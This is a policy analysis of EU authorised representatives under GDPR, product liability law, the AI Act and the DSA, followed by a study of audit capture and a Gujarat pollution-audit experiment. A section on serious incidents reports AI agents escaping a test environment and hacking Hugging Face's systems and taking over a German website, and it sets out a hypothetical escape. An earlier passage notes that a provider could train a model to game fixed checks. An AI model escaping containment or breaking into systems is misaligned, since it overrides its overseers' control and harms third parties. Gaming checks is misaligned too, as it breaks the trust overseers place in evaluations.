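The representative also has more leverage over the manufacturer than Prighter has over DeepSeek. If the manufacturer breaches its obligations, the representative must end the mandate and then tell the authority why, along with the notified body if one assessed the device. The manufacturer would then have to find a new representative after the old one had reported it, whereas a company that loses its GDPR representative can hire another within a week without any regulator learning why the first one left.

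In Rondon, Mrs Justice Collins Rice reasoned that legislators who wanted representatives to be liable would have said so more clearly. The EU's legislators did say so for medical devices in 2017, a year after they adopted the GDPR. Under Article 11(5) of the medical devices regulation, if a manufacturer outside the EU has not met its general obligations, the representative is liable for defective devices "jointly and severally" with the manufacturer. An injured patient can claim the whole sum from either of them, and the one who pays can try to recover it from the other. This matters most when the manufacturer is out of reach or insolvent.

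The representative may end up paying for a design it had no power to change, because the mandate can't transfer the manufacturer's design duties to it. The rule gives the representative a strong reason to read the technical file before it signs, and to refuse clients whose files look inadequate. It is harder to say whether that reason is strong enough in practice. The scandal over PIP breast implants raised the same question about certifiers, and a later section discusses it.

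### Software under the new liability directive

The Product Liability Directive extends a version of this exposure to representatives in general. It replaces a 1985 directive for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether software was a "product" under the old directive. The new definition includes software, and the preamble confirms that this covers AI systems and programs used through the cloud. The new rules will apply to a chatbot launched in 2027, but not to DeepSeek's R1, which was released in January 2025. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

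Under Article 8, a person injured by a product whose manufacturer is outside the EU can sue the importer and the authorised representative as well as the manufacturer. If neither the importer nor the representative is in the EU, the fulfilment provider is liable. A distributor, and in some cases an online marketplace, can also become liable if it fails to identify one of these businesses within a month of being asked. The 1985 directive did not mention representatives. The new directive is also stricter than the device rules in one respect, because the claimant does not have to show that the manufacturer breached its regulatory duties.

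The treatment of updates matters most for AI. Under the old rules, a defendant could avoid liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after the product went on the market. That defence is no longer available where the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including an update or the lack of a necessary safety update. If the maker of the talking toy updates its model and the new version tells a child to do something dangerous, the representative in the EU could be liable even if it didn't know about the update.

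The representative would also struggle to defend itself. A court can presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. To rebut the presumption, the representative would need the manufacturer's test records. Before accepting the mandate, a careful representative will therefore want an indemnity and a contractual right to those records and to notice of updates.

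The directive defines an authorised representative as someone in the EU with a manufacturer's written mandate to act for it in specified tasks. The definition isn't confined to tasks under product safety law, so a court may have to decide whether it includes a software company's GDPR representative. Even if it does, people could claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data not used professionally, so the Berlin commissioner's complaint about data going to China would not qualify.

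Member states must write the directive into their own law, also by 9 December 2026. If a state is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive against a private company and would have to sue under the older national rules. A representative's liability may therefore depend for some time on where the claim arises.

### Do authorities find anyone at the address?

The duties to hold and check documents depend on the person named on the box being real. The European Commission looked into this in its 2025 report on Article 4, relying mainly on a survey by the consultancy Deloitte. Of the EU's roughly 1,000 market surveillance authorities, 118 answered, 25 of them German. Sixty manufacturers also answered, but only two importers, one fulfilment provider and no authorised representatives did, so the survey provides very little evidence of how the businesses that act for foreign manufacturers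 see the job.

The authorities reported 29,745 checks on Article 4 in 2022. In 7% of the checks, the product had no responsible operator indicated. In another 5%, the product had contact details, but the operator was unreachable or declined responsibility. This combined failure rate of 12% can miss fictitious companies, because inspectors normally just look for the operator's name on the product, often while checking something else, and they can't tell from a label whether the company exists.

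Authorities from 11 member states ran a harder test between July and December 2023 on 215 online offers from sellers outside the EU, aiming for about ten products per authority. They asked each seller, usually the manufacturer, to name its responsible operator in the EU, and 43% did. They then wrote to the operators named, and only 34% of those confirmed the role. The authorities could treat 31 of the 215 offers, or 14%, as compliant with Article 4.

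The sample was not random, and it covered only 37% of the product sectors under Article 4. Some sellers may have had a genuine operator but ignored an email from an unfamiliar authority, so the true share could be higher than 14%. The figures also don't separate invented companies from real ones that had never heard of the product or didn't reply. That difference hardly matters to an inspector dealing with a dangerous product, who gets no help from the operator in any of these cases.

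Marketplaces have since become better at naming responsible persons. The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) reports that authorities checked nearly 1,700 listings for childcare and gym products on 35 marketplaces in 2026. Only 58% of the listings gave the manufacturer's details, the responsible person and the product's identification together, and the authorities sent the marketplaces 560 orders about the rest. Some of the listings that failed may have named a responsible person but lacked a product identifier. More importantly, the authorities checked what the listings displayed, so if two thirds of the names were still as hard to confirm as in 2023, a listing could pass with a useless name.

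A real operator may still neglect the job. Inspectors in eight countries tested 83 models of safety shoe and found 82% non-compliant, according to The Brussels Times' *Safety shoes failing EU rules spark recalls, bans, and fines* (2026). The most common problems were weak anti-static properties and poor resistance to impacts and punctures. A responsible operator could plausibly miss these, since Article 4 does not require it to test a shoe. But some models had no declaration of conformity. Article 4 covers protective equipment such as safety shoes, so a business in the EU should have verified that the declaration existed, and it either did not check or ignored the missing document.

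Customs checks don't make up for gaps in labelling, because customs declarations don't include the responsible operator and officers have to open a parcel to find the name. The European Commission writes that this "basically prevents any effective enforcement at EU external borders", although enforcement there was a core aim of Article 4. About 2.3 billion items worth €150 or less entered the EU in 2023. By 2025 the number of low-value parcels had reached about 5.9 billion, according to a letter from 88 associations reported by World Footwear. Customs officers are also checking a falling share of goods, according to a Commission report described in iBusiness' *Onlinehandel treibt EU-Zollkontrollen in Überlastung* (2026).

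Unsurprisingly, Article 4 has had no visible effect on whether products are safe and lawful. Authorities found non-compliance in 12% of their checks on the products it covers, both in 2019, before it applied, and in 2022. The rate for all products fell from 11% to 9% over the same period. The comparison is weak because authorities choose what to inspect and may have become better at finding bad products. Article 4 had also applied for only about a year and a half by the end of 2022. Still, half of the authorities that answered saw no change in compliance, and most of the others had no opinion.

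The best evidence in favour of responsible persons concerns those whom authorities manage to reach. In cases of suspected non-compliance, 72% of authorities said that these operators always or mostly responded. The replies came on time in 75% of cases, and the operators collaborated in 73%. It is evidently useful to have a real business with a real connection to the product. Article 4 also costs very little, partly because so few people check whether the operator is there. Most authorities saw no change in their costs, and the few manufacturers that gave an estimate put the cost at 1% to 1.5% of what they spend on complying with EU rules.

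### Proposals to check the name, or replace it

Some authorities told Deloitte that responsible operators should check that compliance information is accurate, not just present, or should answer outright for the product's compliance. More of the concrete suggestions were about online marketplaces, which were not among the four kinds of operator in Article 4. Of the 25 authorities that proposed giving other businesses a role, 14 named marketplaces, and several wanted marketplaces to verify the responsible operator before publishing an offer.

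The Commission took up the idea in its draft European Product Act. The name covers reviews of the Market Surveillance Regulation, the EU's standardisation rules and the general framework for product laws, according to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service. Kroet (2026), in *EU Product Act would levy fee on imported parcels*, reported in September that the draft would make marketplaces responsible for checking products, charge a fee on imports and give customs new digital tools. At the time, the Commission planned to publish the proposal on 6 October. According to Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026), the draft also included liability for marketplaces and centralised enforcement.

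Consumer groups and manufacturers had both lobbied for changes. BEUC (2026), which represents European consumer organisations, pointed out that Article 4 requires an operator in the EU for only 20 of 71 categories of harmonised products. It wanted the requirement extended to all of them, and marketplaces held liable where no manufacturer, importer or representative exists, can be found or does enough. Orgalim, an industry association, asks in its *Position paper on the European Product Act market surveillance* for someone to verify the information given about the EU representative. Both proposals respond to the problem that the authorities found in 2023, but BEUC's would do more, because a liable marketplace has assets in Europe and can remove the product from sale, whereas verification only confirms that a representative exists.

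The Commission's customs reform proposal would make importers give customs the name of the responsible operator before the goods are released. Officers could then search for suspicious patterns without opening parcels, such as one small company listed as responsible for thousands of unrelated products. Someone would still need to contact the company to check that it exists, because importers could submit a fictitious name to customs just as they can print one on a box.

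Consumer law may soon require a representative too. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed that non-EU companies appoint one to cooperate with consumer authorities, and that the Commission itself be able to fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover (Xinhua, *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers*, 2026). A foreign company that sells chatbot subscriptions could then need several EU representatives under different laws, possibly all at the same address. The Parliament and the member states have yet to agree. Even if they do, the Commission may have to collect its fines from companies with no assets in Europe, as the Italian authority has tried to do with Clearview.

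### From toys to hosted models

Product regulators have the advantage of being able to buy a product and test it without relying on the responsible person. The inspectors who tested safety shoes did not need anyone to explain the file before they tried to puncture a sole. They could keep the shoe, test it again a year later and compare it with others from the same batch.

With the talking toy, this works for the plastic, the battery and the radio, but not for the model. If the manufacturer replaces the model on its server, the toy on the laboratory shelf will start giving different answers, while the technical file may still describe the version the manufacturer tested. An authority can test the new version, but it can't go back to the old one to learn what a child heard in March. The EESC's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 on market surveillance and compliance of products*, from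 the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups, recommends that future revisions address the specific characteristics of AI, which surely include the fact that a model can be replaced after the product is sold.

A model that people use directly over the internet also isn't shipped or stored in a warehouse, so customs can't stop it. An importer can refuse to buy a bad toy, and a fulfilment provider can refuse to ship it. Without physical goods, a foreign provider's representative is often the only one of these intermediaries left, and it has the least control over the product. App stores are the closest equivalent to the marketplaces in BEUC's proposal. The Berlin commissioner turned to Apple and Google over DeepSeek, but both kept offering the app, so a duty on marketplaces would have to be clear enough that a store couldn't ignore such a request.

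The GPSR's check of a product against its file would carry over to AI systems better than the rest of product law. A representative for a hosted model could keep a record of each version and of the provider's own test results. After every update, it could ask the model a fixed set of questions, repeating each many times because the answers vary, and ask the provider to explain any marked change. These checks would miss faults that only an expert would think to look for, and a provider could train its model to do well on questions used in earlier checks. They would also cost far more than €39 a month. But the representative could run them through the same interface as any customer, if the provider told it when the model changed.

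## What can an authorised representative under the EU AI Act see and do?

A foreign company that offers a hosted model in Europe may also need a representative under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Unlike a GDPR representative, this representative must check part of its client's compliance, and must resign and tell the authorities if the client appears to be breaking the Act. The Act contains two versions of the role, which differ in how much the representative must check, when its duties start and whether anyone can fine it.

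Article 22 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. Paul Friedl, a lawyer writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that these systems either form part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or are used in one of eight sensitive areas, such as education and employment. Article 54 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Large language models are the main example. In both cases, a provider outside the EU must appoint its representative by written mandate before putting the system or model on the EU market.

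### What applies in December 2026

Only Article 54 applies so far. It took effect on 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers a year later. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

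The Article 22 duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that came into force six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets the new dates: 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management, and the rest as still in development.

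The amendments did not change the wording of either article. But they require the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it will limit certain duties for AI in products whose own laws protect people at least as well. Those duties could include the ones in Article 22. For example, the Commission might decide that the representative for an AI medical device doesn't need the Article 22 duties as well as those in the device rules.

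Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU doesn't need a representative for a model it releases under a free and open-source licence if it also publishes the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the architecture and information on usage. This exception doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Friedl's summary omits this limit, so the developer of a very large open-source model who relied on it could wrongly conclude that it was exempt.

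### Documents that exist and documents that are true

The table compares the two roles, using the texts in the European Commission's *Article 22* and on the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| Task | High-risk systems (Article 22) | General-purpose models (Article 54) |
|---|---|---|
| Verify | That the provider has drawn up its declaration of conformity and technical documentation, and carried out an appropriate conformity assessment | That the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and fulfilled all its obligations under Articles 53 and 55 |
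| Keep for ten years | The declaration, the technical documentation, any certificate and the provider's contact details | The technical documentation and the provider's contact details |
| Supply on a reasoned request | Everything needed to demonstrate conformity, including logs under the provider's control | Everything needed to demonstrate compliance |
| Cooperate | In any action on the system, particularly to reduce its risks | In any action on the model, including when another company has built it into a system |
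| Receive letters, in addition to or instead of the provider | From the competent authorities | From the AI Office and the competent authorities |

Suppose a company in Toronto sells German employers a program that ranks job applicants. In 2028, its representative in Berlin checks that the technical documentation, the signed declaration and a record of the conformity assessment are on file. The representative has then verified what Article 22 requires, even if the company made up the accuracy figures for older applicants. An outside certifier probably won't have caught this either, because the company will have assessed its own program. Among the eight sensitive areas, outside certifiers, which the Act calls notified bodies, currently assess only biometric systems.

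Article 22 contains one duty to check that information is correct. Providers must register many high-risk systems in an EU database, and if the provider does this itself, the representative must ensure that its own name and address, listed in point 3 of the entry, are correct.

Article 54 is much more demanding, because the representative must verify that the provider has "fulfilled" its obligations. Steptoe's *Obligations for Authorized Representatives of General-Purpose AI models* reads this as covering the technical documentation and all of the provider's other obligations. Friedl points out that these include evaluating the most powerful models and testing them adversarially (trying to make them misbehave), and that checking this work can require a wide range of internal documents. A representative who took the duty seriously would therefore be doing something close to an audit.

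The article asks the representative only to verify what the provider has done, and only under the AI Act, so the representative would still not be guaranteeing the result. A machine-generated summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu goes further, describing the representative as "responsible for ensuring the AI model meets all EU regulations". A customer who read only the summary might think that someone in Europe vouches for the model.

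Even a public document can be hard to verify. Article 53 requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, has found 80 such summaries and graded 64 of them on transparency and usefulness. One from the French developer Pleias got an A+ for both. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and DeepSeek's for its V4 model got a D+ for both. The representative has to decide whether a summary graded D+ is detailed enough to fulfil the obligation.

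*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains the method behind the grades, which uses 242 measures. It separates completeness, whether the summary gives the relevant and necessary information, from correctness, whether that information is accurate and reliable. A representative can judge completeness fairly well by reading the summary alongside the AI Office's template. To judge correctness, it would have to compare the summary with the training data or the provider's internal records. If a provider declared that it had not trained on users' conversations, for example, the summary would not show whether this was true.

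Both articles oblige the provider to "enable" its representative to perform its tasks. A representative could rely on this duty, which has no equivalent in the GDPR, to demand test results or an interview with an engineer. But neither article specifies what the provider must show, how the representative should verify anything or what qualifications it needs. The medical device rules at least require an expert in regulation. An AI Act representative could ask its client to sign a statement that the client has fulfilled Articles 53 and 55, and keep the statement on file as evidence of verification, though a court might not accept it.

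The representative must also supply information "necessary to demonstrate" compliance. An authority that suspects a breach will also want evidence against the provider, and would have to rely on the separate duty to cooperate to get it. System logs would often be the best evidence. Article 22 explicitly mentions them but Article 54 does not, although Steptoe assumes that Article 54 covers them when relevant.

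### Resigning and reporting the client

Both articles require the representative to end its mandate if it "considers or has reason to consider" that the provider is breaching its obligations under the Act. The representative must immediately tell the authority that it has resigned and why, as a medical device representative must. Its threat to resign is therefore more credible than a GDPR representative's. A provider needs a representative before it can lawfully put a new model on the EU market, and Friedl warns that authorities can restrict a model whose provider has not appointed one.

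The threat should work best for breaches that anyone can see. The AI Accountability Lab found no training summary for 46 models that it thinks require one, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The lab's list is preliminary, and it may have missed some summaries. But a representative could ask its client for the missing summary and explain that it may otherwise have to resign and inform the AI Office, which would be an easy way to get the document published.

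The threat is harder to use against a breach the provider conceals. If a provider skips a security test and leaves it out of the technical documentation, the representative has no reason to suspect anything. The phrase "has reason to consider" seems to cover representatives who ignore warning signs, but a representative who asks few questions won't come across many.

A representative that resigns also loses the client's fees, and it could lose other business if it becomes known for reporting clients. The Act offers no compensation for these losses. Since providers choose their own representatives, a provider with something to hide can look for a firm that rarely asks questions.

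Even when the representative resigns, the authority loses its local contact just when it has learned of a possible breach. EU product law handles this better because the responsible operator reports a risky product and stays in its role to help. An AI Act representative may warn its client informally, but the Act provides no period for correcting a breach and does not require the representative to stay until a successor takes over. It also has no rule on who keeps the ten-year file after the resignation. The mandate could require the outgoing representative to hand the file to its successor, or to the AI Office if there isn't one.

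The duty also has no threshold of seriousness, so read literally, it would force a representative to resign over a training summary published a week late. Most representatives will probably read it less strictly, which is sensible, but then a firm paid by the provider decides which breaches the AI Office hears about.

### Who can be fined

An Article 22 representative can be fined for neglecting its own duties. As Friedl notes, Article 99(4)(b) sets the maximum at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones, so a representative firm with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

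Friedl applies Article 99(4)(b) to AI Act representatives in general, but it refers only to duties under Article 22, so the text doesn't support applying it to representatives under Article 54. Article 101, the separate rule for general-purpose models, lets the Commission fine "providers" and doesn't mention their representatives. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) also describes it as a power to fine a provider.

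Article 99 gives Friedl's broader reading some support. It also tells member states to set penalties for breaches by "operators", which the Act defines to include authorised representatives of both kinds. A state could try to use this to fine an Article 54 representative. But the representative would have good grounds to challenge the fine, because the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the chapter on general-purpose models.

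In December 2026, a representative can probably neglect its duties under the AI Act without risking a direct fine. The duties in Article 54 apply, but neither article on fines mentions them. Article 99 provides a fine for breaching the duties in Article 22, but those duties don't start until December 2027. If an Article 54 representative gives the AI Office misleading information, the Commission may be able to fine the provider, who could then try to recover the money under its contract with the representative.

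Compensation claims from people injured by AI products may soon be a bigger financial risk to representatives than regulators' fines. Under the new Product Liability Directive, a representative can be liable for a foreign manufacturer's defective software, and the directive's definition of a representative seems to cover those appointed under the AI Act. A representative who verifies nothing might therefore avoid a fine but still have to compensate an injured person.

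### The stricter rule in the Digital Services Act

The EU had already set a stricter rule for online services in the 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA). Article 13 requires services without an EU establishment to designate a legal representative. Authorities can hold this representative liable for breaches of the DSA, in addition to any action against the service itself. The service must give its representative the powers and resources to cooperate promptly with authorities and comply with their decisions. It must also give the representative's name and contact details to the national coordinator and publish them.

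The AI Act's drafters could have copied this wording two years later, but they required the provider to "enable" its representative without mentioning resources or liability for the provider's breaches. As in Rondon, the omission suggests that the legislators did not intend such liability.

The two laws also give a representative different reasons to act when its client breaks the rules. A DSA representative may have to pay for the breach, so it has a financial reason to get the breach fixed or to refuse the client at the outset. An AI Act representative has to stop representing the client. The DSA's approach looks better for an authority that wants the problem solved, provided the representative really has the powers it is supposed to have. A contract can authorise a firm in Dublin to comply with an order to change a model, but the engineers and servers are still in California. A small firm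 also can't pay a penalty scaled to a large platform's business. Liability would probably drive such firms out of the market, leaving the work to the platforms' own subsidiaries and a few well-insured specialists.

### Subsidiary or service firm

It is difficult to tell who represents the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Article 54 requires the representative to show its mandate to the AI Office on request, but it doesn't create a public register of representatives. In January 2025, the AI Office presented a draft template for training summaries that included the name of the authorised representative (AI Office, 2025). The published summaries are therefore the most likely place to find out whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google uses its own European subsidiary or a service firm.

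At least one firm sells representation to these providers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Prighter's founder, Andreas Mätzler, writes that the firm represents providers of general-purpose models, but does not name them. Mätzler describes the AI Office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative. On 24 August the office sent providers its first formal requests for information. In Mätzler's view, these show that it now expects providers to have prepared their documents and appointed a representative. Because Prighter sells representation, Mätzler has an interest in emphasising the need for a representative. Still, the account suggests that hired representatives already deal with the office's questions, including additional questions to providers of models with systemic risk.

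A subsidiary can get answers from headquarters more easily than a service firm can, and it doesn't risk losing a client by asking awkward questions. But a subsidiary in Dublin seems very unlikely to resign as representative and report its American parent to the AI Office, since the parent appoints its directors and can dismiss them. A service firm is freer to resign, but it is less likely to learn of anything that would require it to.

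### A serious incident, from the representative's file

The incidents of 2026 show what an authority is likely to ask. In July, models in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke out and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) notes that OpenAI itself disclosed this to the AI Office. The office later judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their incidents to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. The office sent both companies requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

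Suppose a smaller developer in California has no office in the EU and has hired a firm in Vienna as its Article 54 representative. The developer's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escape a test environment and break into another company's servers, and the AI Office writes to the firm.

It first asks which model was involved. The representative can send the technical documentation for every model its client has put on the EU market. But if the agents were running on an unreleased model, that documentation may contain nothing about it, because the provider does not have to appoint a representative until it is ready to put a model on the market. The law is also uncertain here. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’*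 (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

The office then asks what the developer knew about the danger beforehand. If the model is on the market and presents systemic risk, the documentation should describe the developer's evaluations and adversarial tests, and the representative can forward it the same day. The representative can't tell whether the developer left out other tests with worse results. The developer holds the full records of what the agents did in testing.

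Next, the office wants to know when staff noticed the break-in and why they didn't report it sooner. Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The answer is in the developer's logs and internal messages, whereas the representative knows only when its client told it, which could be much later. In another incident, The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents took over a German website in May and that the European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report. Hennis cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known about the episode for weeks before saying anything publicly.

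The representative may also have to decide whether its client should have reported the incident. Hennis doubts that the website takeover met the Act's definition of a serious incident, since nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running. Herbosch argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) found that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a third incident, known as RubyGems, and noted that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. If the developer in California files nothing, its representative has to judge whether this is a breach that obliges the representative to resign, but only the developer has the facts needed to judge that.

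Finally, the office asks what will prevent another escape. The representative can pass on a list of corrective measures, but only the developer can show that they are in place, and showing that they work requires a new test. The Commission can pressure the developer directly. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who said in September that the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. After the website takeover, Regnier said the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI itself.

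The firm in Vienna could prepare for such a letter when it negotiates its mandate. It could require the developer to tell it about any escape within a day, preserve the logs, and name an engineer who is allowed to speak to the AI Office. The firm still couldn't explain the escape, but it could put the office in touch with someone who can.

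## Why do auditors go easy on the firms that pay them, and what changes that?

A representative may take its client's side, but an auditor is supposed to report what it finds even if the client won't like it. This is difficult because of how auditors are usually paid. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) point out that in markets from financial accounting to timber certification, the audited firm chooses the auditor, pays it and receives its report. An auditor who fails too many clients may lose business. When an auditor's judgement is biased towards the firm that selects or pays it, this is called audit capture, and it can happen without a bribe.

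### When a false pass pays

Suppose an auditor discovers that a client has failed a standard. It can report the failure and risk losing the client, or pass the client and risk getting caught. If the auditor cares only about money, a false pass pays when

expected loss of future fees > chance of detection × penalty

The left side is the average cost to the auditor of an honest fail. If the client is worth $300,000 in future fees and is as likely to leave as to stay, the expected loss is $150,000. The right side is the average cost of a false pass. The figures here and in the table are invented.

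| Arrangement | Fees at risk from an honest fail | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | Does a false pass pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client picks the auditor, few checks | $150,000 | 5% | $500,000 | $25,000 | Yes |
| Client picks the auditor, many checks | $150,000 | 40% | $500,000 | $200,000 | No |
| Client picks the auditor, few checks, heavy penalty | $150,000 | 5% | $4 million | $200,000 | No |
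| Regulator picks the auditor, few checks | $10,000 | 5% | $500,000 | $25,000 | No |

If an auditor risks losing $150,000 in fees by being honest and the penalty for dishonesty is $500,000, honesty makes financial sense only when the chance of detection exceeds 30%. A regulator who can't afford that many checks could raise the penalty, but a small audit firm that owes $4 million will probably go bankrupt and pay only part of it. Assigning the auditor is cheaper. The client then can't punish an honest auditor by hiring someone else, so even rare checks may be enough.

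The inequality leaves out the cost of doing the audit. An auditor who has already decided to pass the firm doesn't need to measure anything. If skipping the work saves $60,000, a false pass is worth $210,000 instead of $150,000, and a 40% chance of detection no longer deters the auditor.

It also assumes that the auditor knows its report is false. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore disputed this in 2002. According to Duflo and colleagues' summary, they argued that auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Such an auditor gives the client the benefit of the doubt on one figure after another and sincerely believes the resulting report. Heavier penalties won't do much about this, because people who think they are being honest don't expect to be punished. Loosening the auditor's tie to the client should reduce both deliberate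 lying and unconscious bias.

### Reputation as a reply

The legal scholars Reinier Kraakman and John Coffee are more hopeful about auditors. In their theory, an auditor is a gatekeeper, an outsider who can prevent misconduct by withholding approval that a firm needs, for example to sell shares. The client may make a fortune from a misleading report while the auditor earns only its fee, so the auditor should be much easier to deter than the client.

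Reputation could provide this deterrent without any regulator. An auditor's approval is valuable because other people trust it, so an auditor with many clients would be foolish to risk losing the others to keep one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an audit firm has 200 clients, each worth $150,000 in future fees, and would lose a tenth of them if it were caught giving a false pass. It would lose $3 million in fees on top of the $500,000 penalty. Even at a 5% chance of detection, the expected cost of a false pass is now $175,000, which is more than the $150,000 the firm risks losing by honestly failing a client.

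Concern for their reputation restrains auditors only if somebody finds out that a statement they approved was false. A false statement about a company's cash may be exposed when the money runs out, but one about air pollution may never be, because nobody who breathes the air can trace it to one chimney. The people who find out must also have some say in who gets hired. Investors can demand an auditor they trust, but a factory's neighbours usually can't. The factory may prefer a lenient auditor, so a reputation for going easy can bring in business.

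Clients must also want a believable report, not just one that satisfies the law. Even in a firm with a lot to lose, the partner in charge of a large client may depend on that client for a bonus or promotion, while colleagues would bear most of the damage from a scandal.

Credit rating agencies should be a favourable case for the reputation argument, because investors use their ratings and eventually learn which borrowers defaulted. But many agencies take their fees from the companies whose bonds they rate. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The gap between the ratings was wider where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. The agencies may have differed in other ways, but that wouldn't easily explain this pattern.

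Also in 2011, Griffin and Tang found a similar problem inside a single agency. Its surveillance team, which monitored existing ratings, judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings. The size of the difference predicted later downgrades. Some people at the agency could see the risk, so better training alone would not have solved the problem.

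In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to upfront payment. An agency that is paid before it rates a bond has less reason to offer a good rating to win the job. But it may still want to rate the company's next bond, so upfront payment protects only some of the fees it could lose by giving a bad rating.

### False readings in Gujarat

A field experiment by Duflo and colleagues in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, tested a much more thorough reform. In 1996 the state's High Court had introduced compulsory environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the plant's air and wastewater, and reported to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

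The rules on auditors were fairly strict, but the plants still chose and paid them. Each audit team had four members with degrees in relevant sciences or engineering, and the board recertified it every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, which limited how familiar the two could become. The board could also strike off auditors who filed false reports.

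Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants that reported a payment under this system paid 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have been taking all the required measurements. The board assumed the reports were unreliable and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry went to court to abolish the requirement, arguing that the board didn't follow up on the reports, but lost.

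The researchers worked with the board on a two-year experiment that began in 2009. It covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 plants under a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, whatever the report said.
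- Engineering colleges that did not audit these plants themselves made unannounced back-checks, second measurements to test whether the auditor's report was true. They repeated 20% of the readings, for the same pollutants and in the same places, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

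Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had no warning that this could happen, so the results show how reliable ordinary audits were.

Auditors' reports under the old system were unreliable. The legal limit for particles such as soot and dust in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met this limit, but back-checks found 59% above it. Auditors also placed 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of the permitted level, while the back-checks found only 19% in that range.

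The back-checks did not bunch just under 150, as they would have if plants had been spending only enough on filters to meet the limit. An auditor inventing a number, however, has good reason to choose one just under the limit, because it passes without looking suspiciously clean. Some very clean plants also seem to have received readings just under the limit, perhaps because making up a number was cheaper than measuring and documenting a low one. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

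### What the reform changed, and which part did it

Auditors under the reformed system were 80% less likely to report a false pass, but they didn't become completely honest. They still put 39% of the particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, which rules out the explanation that the reform simply attracted better auditors. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the reformed system. Honesty evidently depended on the terms of the job as well as the character of the firm. This is also some evidence against the strongest version of the argument about unconscious bias, since auditors could report truthfully when they had an incentive to. But an auditor who invents a reading knows it is false, so the experiment is weaker evidence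 about auditors who have to make difficult judgements.

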